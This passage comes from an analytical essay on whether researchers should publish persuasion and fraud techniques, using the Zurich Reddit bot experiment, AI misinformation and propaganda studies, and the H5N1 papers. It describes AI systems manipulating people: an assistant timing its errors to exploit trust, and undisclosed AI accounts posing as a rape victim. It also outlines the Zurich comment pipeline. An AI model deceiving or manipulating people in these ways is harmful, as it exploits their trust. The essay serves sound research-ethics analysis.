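where *n*ₛ and *n*ᶠ are the numbers of successes and failures a person has seen, and *w*ₛ and *w*ᶠ are how heavily each counts. Suppose a failure counts twice as much as a success, with weights of 2 and 1. After four correct answers, trust stands at 5/6, or 83 per cent. One wrong answer cuts it to 5/8, or 63 per cent, and two more correct ones bring it back to 70 per cent. An assistant that can predict these changes can work out when a wrong answer will do the most damage. A second version replaced the psychological model with a neural network trained on data, and both versions harmed the teams.

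The systems learned these strategies without a written description, so no author could have prevented them by staying silent. The tasks were very narrow, though. Each had a handful of possible moves, a clear score, and a simulated person on whom the system could practise without limit. A conversation about someone's life savings is much harder to simulate, and simulated readers proved a poor guide to real ones in Guo and colleagues' tests of their playbook. Real conversations labelled with their results would be better training material, and Hackenburg and colleagues' post-training experiments show that a model can learn from them. A company with millions of such conversations is far better placed to rediscover an author's technique than a lone fraudster.

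A method that a machine finds in this way exists at first only as numbers in a network. Dezfouli and colleagues studied their systems' strategies to learn where human choice is weak, and hope the work can help people detect and avoid bad decisions. CSIRO, the Australian science agency where two of them worked, publicised the research with the same aim. But explaining a machine's strategy in words also lets people learn it, so researchers still have to decide whether to publish a method that no human invented.

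### What a delay is worth

Suppose that publishing a technique would lead to 1,000 more frauds a year, and that readers who recognised the technique would prevent 400, for a net increase of 600. If others will find and publish the technique anyway, withholding it prevents those 600 frauds a year only until they do, so the total prevented is 600 multiplied by the number of years of delay.

| Situation | Misuse added per year | Defence added per year | Length of silence | Effect of silence |
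|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others publish it in five years | 10 | 4 | 5 years | Prevents 30 units |
| Others publish it in four months | 10 | 4 | 4 months | Prevents 2 units |
| Manipulators already use it and the public doesn't know | 1 | 4 | 5 years | Costs 15 units |

The first two rows differ only in how much is at stake. Publishing a harmful method still does harm even if others would soon rediscover it, but the sooner they would, the smaller the benefit of silence, and the drawbacks of secrecy, *C*, may outweigh it. An author who would lose 5 units' worth of credibility and outside criticism by staying silent should still stay silent if the delay is five years, but not if it is four months.

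If a leading AI model can already find a persuasion technique, an author who withholds it should not count on delaying others for years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that openly available models trail the leading ones by a matter of months. A developer can restrict what its own model will do, but once people can download a comparable model, anyone with the skill to remove its safeguards can use it to look for such techniques. The estimate concerns general ability and does not show when a leading model will first be able to find a particular technique.

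The sign changes in the last row of the table because manipulators already have the method. Publication gives them little and mostly warns people who had no warning before. This is the best form of the argument from rediscovery, but it requires that fraudsters have already found the method and that their targets have not, while the usual form requires only that fraudsters could find it.

An author will rarely know which row applies. With these figures, publication adds 10 units of misuse if manipulators lack the method and 1 unit if they already have it, and it adds 4 units of defence in either case. The expected misuse equals the defence when the probability that manipulators already have the method is two in three. If the probability is higher, she does better to publish, leaving aside everything else under *B* and *C*.

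A fraudster might also find the method and tell only his friends. Her silence would then do 3 units of harm a year, because the public would still have no warning. If he took five years to find it, another ten years of silence would cancel out all the harm she had prevented. If he took four months, eight more months would be enough. A decision to withhold can therefore become harmful without the author knowing, and reports from fraud victims would be better evidence of this than her own sense of how clever the method was.

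### Known ideas and the cost of searching

Repeating a published method can still create an attention hazard, because it shortens what Bostrom calls "a vast search task" for an adversary. The more accurately defenders identify the greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

How much time a fraudster saves when an article identifies the best script depends on how quickly he could test the scripts himself. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are fifty published scripts for a fraud, that an ordinary one works on 1 person in 1,000 and that the best works on 2. In 10,000 attempts he could expect about 10 successes with an ordinary script and 20 with the best, usually enough to tell them apart. Testing all fifty would take 500,000 attempts. A lone caller making 50 telephone calls a day would need 10,000 working days, or about forty years, and the article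 would save him that work. A fraudster with an automated system that sends 100,000 messages a day could run the same test in five days, so the article would save him little. As more fraudsters automate, ranking known methods in public should become less dangerous, though it will still help those who can't.

### Publication as training data

Anything an author publishes online may end up in the data used to train AI systems. A model trained on her article could explain the technique to someone who has never heard of her, adapt it to his target, and translate it into other languages. Deleting the article later would not remove the technique from a model already trained on it, or from copies of that model on other people's computers.

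One article is a very small part of a large model's training data, which already includes a great deal about persuasion. Telling a model to use a published technique also does not necessarily make it more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with moral recasting and deep canvassing. Publishing a method is more dangerous when it is new, works well and appears nowhere else.

Many chatbots can search the web and read pages, so they could use an article even if it were kept out of their training data. A user who knows what to ask for could have a chatbot apply the method within minutes of publication. However, developers of fraud filters can use the same article, and a filter given examples of the method may detect it in a message to someone who has never heard of it.

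## Choices between full publication and silence

An author who wants to share her method with makers of fraud filters but keep it from fraudsters has options besides publishing everything or saying nothing. The table lists six of them for a technique that works and is not yet widely known, ordered roughly from most to least open.

| What the author does | What a manipulator gets | What a defender gets | What a sceptical reader gets |
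|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything, including scripts and data | A working method with examples to copy | The same material, for warnings, training and filters | The means to check the claim |
| Publishes the findings and gives the materials to approved applicants | The general idea and proof that it works, plus the materials if he can pass as a researcher | The findings, and the materials after a delay | The findings, and perhaps a check by someone with access |
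| Publishes the findings and keeps the materials | The general idea and proof that it works | Enough for a warning, but probably not for a filter | A result she can weigh but not repeat exactly |
| Reports in confidence to banks, police or online platforms | Nothing, unless someone leaks the report | Full details, for those who receive the report | Nothing |
| Announces only that the technique exists | The knowledge that a search would succeed | A reason to look for it, with little to go on | A claim without evidence |
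| Says nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Announcing only that a technique exists is usually a poor choice, because it helps fraudsters more than anyone else. It makes more sense if the author needs money to develop a defence and an independent reviewer can vouch for her.

A confidential report can help some defenders more than a published article would. A bank that knows the method can delay payments that fit the pattern without explaining why. But the report does not help a widower whose new friend asks for cash, unless a recipient passes on a warning.

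An author can also combine these options over time. Security researchers often report a flaw to the software's maker, wait a fixed period such as 90 days, and then publish. A similar delay could be useful for some fraud techniques. Customers would still be susceptible after 90 days, but banks could use the time to change their rules on large transfers.

### What persuasion researchers withhold

Guo and colleagues published the findings of their misinformation playbook but restricted some of the materials. They held back the corpus of claims labelled by strategy, the briefings that taught people the strategies, the prompts that told a language model to use them, and the 2,000 false claims it wrote. They fear that someone could use these to build or train a model for deceptive persuasion. Other researchers can apply for access, and Guo and colleagues will consider their credentials, purpose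 and commitment to reducing the risk of misuse. Once a journal accepts the paper, they plan to put most of the rest in a public repository, including the analysis code and the 280 claims from the experiments.

The researchers acknowledge that the tactics are already widely used, but worry that organising them in one place makes them easier to deploy. Yet the paper already does much of that organising. Its supplement defines all 48 strategies, and the main text shows how often each group of strategies appears and which groups tend to occur together. In the researchers' own test, guidance based on those patterns produced the most believable false claims. The original fact-checked claims are public, and the prompts for labelling them will be. A competent group could therefore rebuild much of the labelled corpus by running a language model over the claims again. The restriction would slow that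 group down and cost it money, and would stop someone who only wanted to download a finished training set.

Restricting the briefings is harder to justify, since they are the defence the study was testing. A teacher who wants to use one with a class has to apply for it, although 285 participants in the final analysis had been assigned to read one. Access is also hard to control. The researchers had to discard three responses that came through a leaked survey link.

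Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, defend a more open policy. They asked three language models to write propaganda articles arguing for given claims, and a classifier labelled as propaganda 99 per cent of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 and 77 per cent of those from Llama 3.1. They print their prompts in an appendix and argue that the experiment posed only trivial challenges, so publishing it "may only be marginally helpful" to malicious actors.

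This is an argument against the second premise, that publication makes harm appreciably more likely or sooner. It is convincing for the prompts, which are mostly requests for a persuasive article in the style of propaganda, something any propagandist would try first. The paper also names the models that complied and several that refused, which might save a propagandist a few attempts. It is more useful to defenders, because it reports that extra training cut the share of Llama's articles that the classifier labelled as propaganda from 77 to 10 per cent, whereas a standing instruction to avoid propaganda did almost nothing to stop GPT-4o. But the classifier measured only style, so the study does not show how many people the articles would have persuaded.

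Jose and colleagues share their training data only on request. Each example pairs a propaganda article with a neutral one on the same subject and labels the neutral one as preferable. Someone could swap the labels to train a model to prefer propaganda, though this would add little if the model already writes propaganda when prompted.

Other researchers disagree about which part of their work is dangerous. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) promises to release its AI-written persuasive texts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, for transparency and reproducibility. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) identifies the prompt that generated its persuasive attacks as the greatest ethical risk, and outlines only the prompt's structure. A prompt lets its user produce new messages on any subject. Finished messages can each be copied or adapted, and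 someone with enough of them can train a model to write more.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes its risks as minimal because it introduces no persuasive model or dataset, but it also acknowledges that its findings about which strategies go with which personality traits could help someone target particular kinds of people. A finding can therefore help a manipulator even if the researchers release nothing else, although tailoring messages to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

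Some papers rely on a warning to discourage misuse. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicted which of two replies on an online debating forum had changed someone's mind. The best version was right about 82 per cent of the time. A fraudster might use such a system to choose between drafts. Hoang and colleagues call this a "dual-use dilemma", print their prompts, and ask others to apply the findings with caution. *I understand your perspective* (2026) similarly warns that developers could use its findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups, and advises against it. Such advice may influence a careless developer, but a fraudster has no reason to follow it.

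### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish findings without the dangerous details involved the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the virus rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier's team submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted one to *Nature*.

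That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Public health laboratories would need those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, so the plan depended on a system for sharing them with people who had a legitimate use for them. No such system existed, and creating one would have meant deciding who qualified in dozens of countries and preventing recipients from passing the details on. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, a group of mostly influenza specialists concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing the full papers after a delay.

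In March the board examined revised manuscripts. It learned that ferrets that caught the Rotterdam virus through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from the first version and the publicity. It also heard that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance. The board voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 to 6 for the Rotterdam paper. Both appeared within three months.

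The reversal shows that managed access needs an organisation to run it, and that a group can misjudge the danger when it works from an unclear draft. It does not show that redaction was a bad idea, since six members still opposed publishing the Rotterdam paper in full. Redaction also would not have kept the whole subject secret, because Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September 2011.

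Redaction would probably work less well for a persuasion technique than for the virus. Few people could have made the virus even with full instructions, and withholding the exact mutations would have left them much more work. People can often use a persuasion technique once they grasp the general idea, so removing the script may not remove much of the danger. But fewer defenders may need the details. A few banks and payment companies could act on a new fraud script, whereas any country with infected poultry might have needed the mutations.

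### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich decided not to publish a persuasion experiment after a dispute over it. They had spent about four months posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers did not tell the members or moderators about the experiment, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

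The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that worked in stages:

1. It chose posts that someone could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three versions of the system.
3. Language models wrote 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. After a researcher had checked the reply, one of the accounts posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

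| Who wrote the comments | What the models had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic version | The post | 17 per cent |
| Personalised version | The post, and a guess at its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18 per cent |
| Community version | Extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9 per cent |
| Human commenters | Not applicable | 3 per cent |

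The draft claims that the AI was between three and six times as persuasive as the human baseline. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers assigned posts at random to the different versions of the AI, but not to AI or human commenters, so the AI may have answered easier posts. They also excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061 they had commented on. A delta also doesn't show whether someone still holds the new view a week later.

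Some of the accounts posed as people such as a rape victim or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, so part of their success may have come from invented experience instead of good arguments. The draft reports that forum members never raised concerns that an AI wrote the comments. But *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that 21 were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, so other members could not see their posts. The remaining 13 posted most of the comments, which totaled 1,783 according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

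When the researchers finally disclosed the experiment, the moderators told the forum's members, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. According to Ho, they argued that publishing the results would encourage other researchers to experiment on the community without consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the moderators' account of the university's reply. The university said that blocking publication was outside its remit, the risks were minimal, and suppression was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights". The moderators also said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

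Reddit then threatened the researchers with legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers apologised. A university spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish, though they were under considerable pressure by then.

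It was unclear who could have stopped the experiment. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher had left before the experiment started and that the researchers were therefore responsible for it.

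The decision not to publish kept very little of the study secret. The researchers took their draft offline, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded it and linked to its own copy. People who want to manipulate others can still read how the system worked, but there is no peer-reviewed paper or full dataset to test the claim that it was six times as persuasive as people.

### Missing consent and dangerous methods

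The moderators opposed publication because nobody had agreed to take part. That objection did not depend on the method being dangerous, and it would have been just as strong if the AI had persuaded no one. Testing the same system on volunteers would have resolved it. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first.

Whether a method is too dangerous to publish does not depend on how the researchers treated their participants. A script for emptying pensioners' bank accounts is just as useful to a fraudster if every participant in the study signed a consent form. Leaving the prompts out of the paper would make a dangerous method harder to copy, but it would not help participants who resent having been experimented on. Asking them for permission to use their data would address some of that resentment, but it would not make the method any safer.

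A general rule against publishing unethical research removes one of the rewards for doing it. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, journals should not accept reports of research that violates its principles. An exception for important results would weaken this deterrent, since researchers who break the rules usually think their results are important. In its reply, the university weighed the value of the findings against the risks of the project but did not address the moderators' concern for people whom later researchers might deceive.

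Suppressing the results as a deterrent, however, deprived the members of r/changemyview, who had already been deceived, of a properly reviewed account of what the bots had done and how well it worked. A journal could publish such an account with a statement of the ethical breach, but the researchers would still be rewarded with a publication.

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent, because people behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive experiments in general, without announcing a particular one. The reader suspected that most would have refused, which is a reason to ask them.

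Anyone who wanted to suppress the Zurich results as dangerous would need evidence that hidden AI persuasion is unusually powerful, but the best test so far found only a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The members of r/changemyview were closer to the open conversation because they had asked for counterarguments, although they did not know an AI was supplying them.

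### The unilateralist's curse

In most persuasion research, the author alone decides whether to publish. That is risky if several people have found the same technique, because any one of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that well-meaning people in this position will act too often. Each makes some error in judging whether release is safe, and the technique comes out if the most optimistic of them is willing to publish. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value at an auction tends to win it and pay too much.

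Imagine that ten people have a technique that would do more harm than good if published, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. It stays secret only if all ten judge correctly. For *n* people who each have a probability *e* of making this error, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If ten people decide independently whether to publish a dangerous technique, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

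Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite error. If the technique is safe and useful, and each of ten people has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. The table shows what happens when the ten people vote and the technique is released only if enough of them approve.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance of releasing a dangerous technique | Chance of blocking a safe one |
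|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 per cent | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26 per cent | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.01 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 9 | Almost zero | 26 per cent |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65 per cent |

A simple majority does best here because it goes wrong only when about half the group makes the same mistake. Real groups do worse, since their members read the same papers and often share the same assumptions. If all ten members relied on a single estimate with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the group's chance of error would also be 10 per cent under any voting rule. Members should therefore write down their judgements before discussing the case.

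Publishing a dangerous script by mistake is harder to correct than withholding a safe one. Nobody can take back a published script, but a group can reconsider a decision to withhold one, as the biosecurity board did after about three months. For a technique that could ruin many people, it is reasonable to require more than a simple majority to publish. If the group withholds the technique, it should set a date to review the decision, because the case is easy to forget when nobody mentions it.

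An author without a committee can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. If her technique was fairly easy to find and nobody has published it, others may have found it and chosen to keep quiet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position lean towards what the group would choose, for instance by discussing the decision with others or deferring to the majority. Authors who have all independently decided to publish should also suspect that they share a bias, since publications help their careers.

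Consulting more people makes a leak more likely. If each adviser has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the technique, the chance of a leak is 6 per cent with three advisers and 18 per cent with ten. With the same 10 per cent error rate per adviser, a majority of three would make the wrong decision about 3 per cent of the time. A small panel is therefore a sensible compromise when a leak would be serious.

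The panel's membership matters as much as its size. University ethics committees mainly protect research participants and may know little about what fraudsters could do with the results. For a fraud technique, the panel could include an investigator who knows which methods are already in circulation, a researcher who can judge whether the effect is real, and someone who works with the likely victims. The author should explain the technique to the panel but not have the deciding vote, because she may gain from publishing it or from being known to hold a powerful secret.

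### Potency and rarity

The panel would need to estimate the technique's potency and its counterfactual rarity. Potency is how much the technique adds to what a typical manipulator can already do. Counterfactual rarity is how likely it is that manipulators have nothing as good and would not soon find it without the author's help. Withholding is worth considering only when both are high. A weak technique does little damage even if nobody else has thought of it, and if fraudsters are already using a strong one, publication mostly helps their targets.

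The table applies the test to two hypothetical techniques for getting money from strangers. All the figures are invented.

| | Mild technique | Severe technique |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per 1,000 attempts with ordinary methods | 20 | 20 |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts with the technique | 21 | 120 |
| Chance that manipulators lack anything as good | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Expected extra victims per 10,000 people approached | 1 | 900 |

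The last row is the number of extra successes per 10,000 attempts multiplied by the chance that manipulators don't already have an equivalent technique. It gives the added harm before accounting for any protection that publication provides.

A researcher who develops the mild technique should publish everything. Even a slight improvement in people's ability to recognise it could prevent more than one fraud, and managed access would waste effort. Full publication would also let other researchers check whether the gain of 1 in 1,000 is real.

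With the severe technique, the author should first suspect a mistake, because a sixfold increase would be extraordinary and she is badly placed to judge it if only she has tested it. An independent team should repeat the test on volunteers with no real savings at stake. If the result holds, she could report the details in confidence to banks and fraud investigators, without announcing that the technique exists, and ask the investigators to watch for it in victims' reports. Once it starts to appear in those reports, it is no longer rare, and the public needs a description of the warning signs, though probably not the full script.

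The real studies are much closer to the mild case. The prompts Jose and colleagues used are hardly rare, because anyone can ask a chatbot for propaganda. Guo and colleagues found only a modest gain in believability, and only with simulated readers. The Zurich system may have been potent, but it combined ordinary steps that many programmers could reproduce. In each case the test favours publishing the main findings, though consent is a separate question.

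The case for withholding is stronger for large collections of conversations labelled with their results. Hackenburg and colleagues paid thousands of people to produce theirs, and a manipulator could not easily rebuild such a collection from a description.
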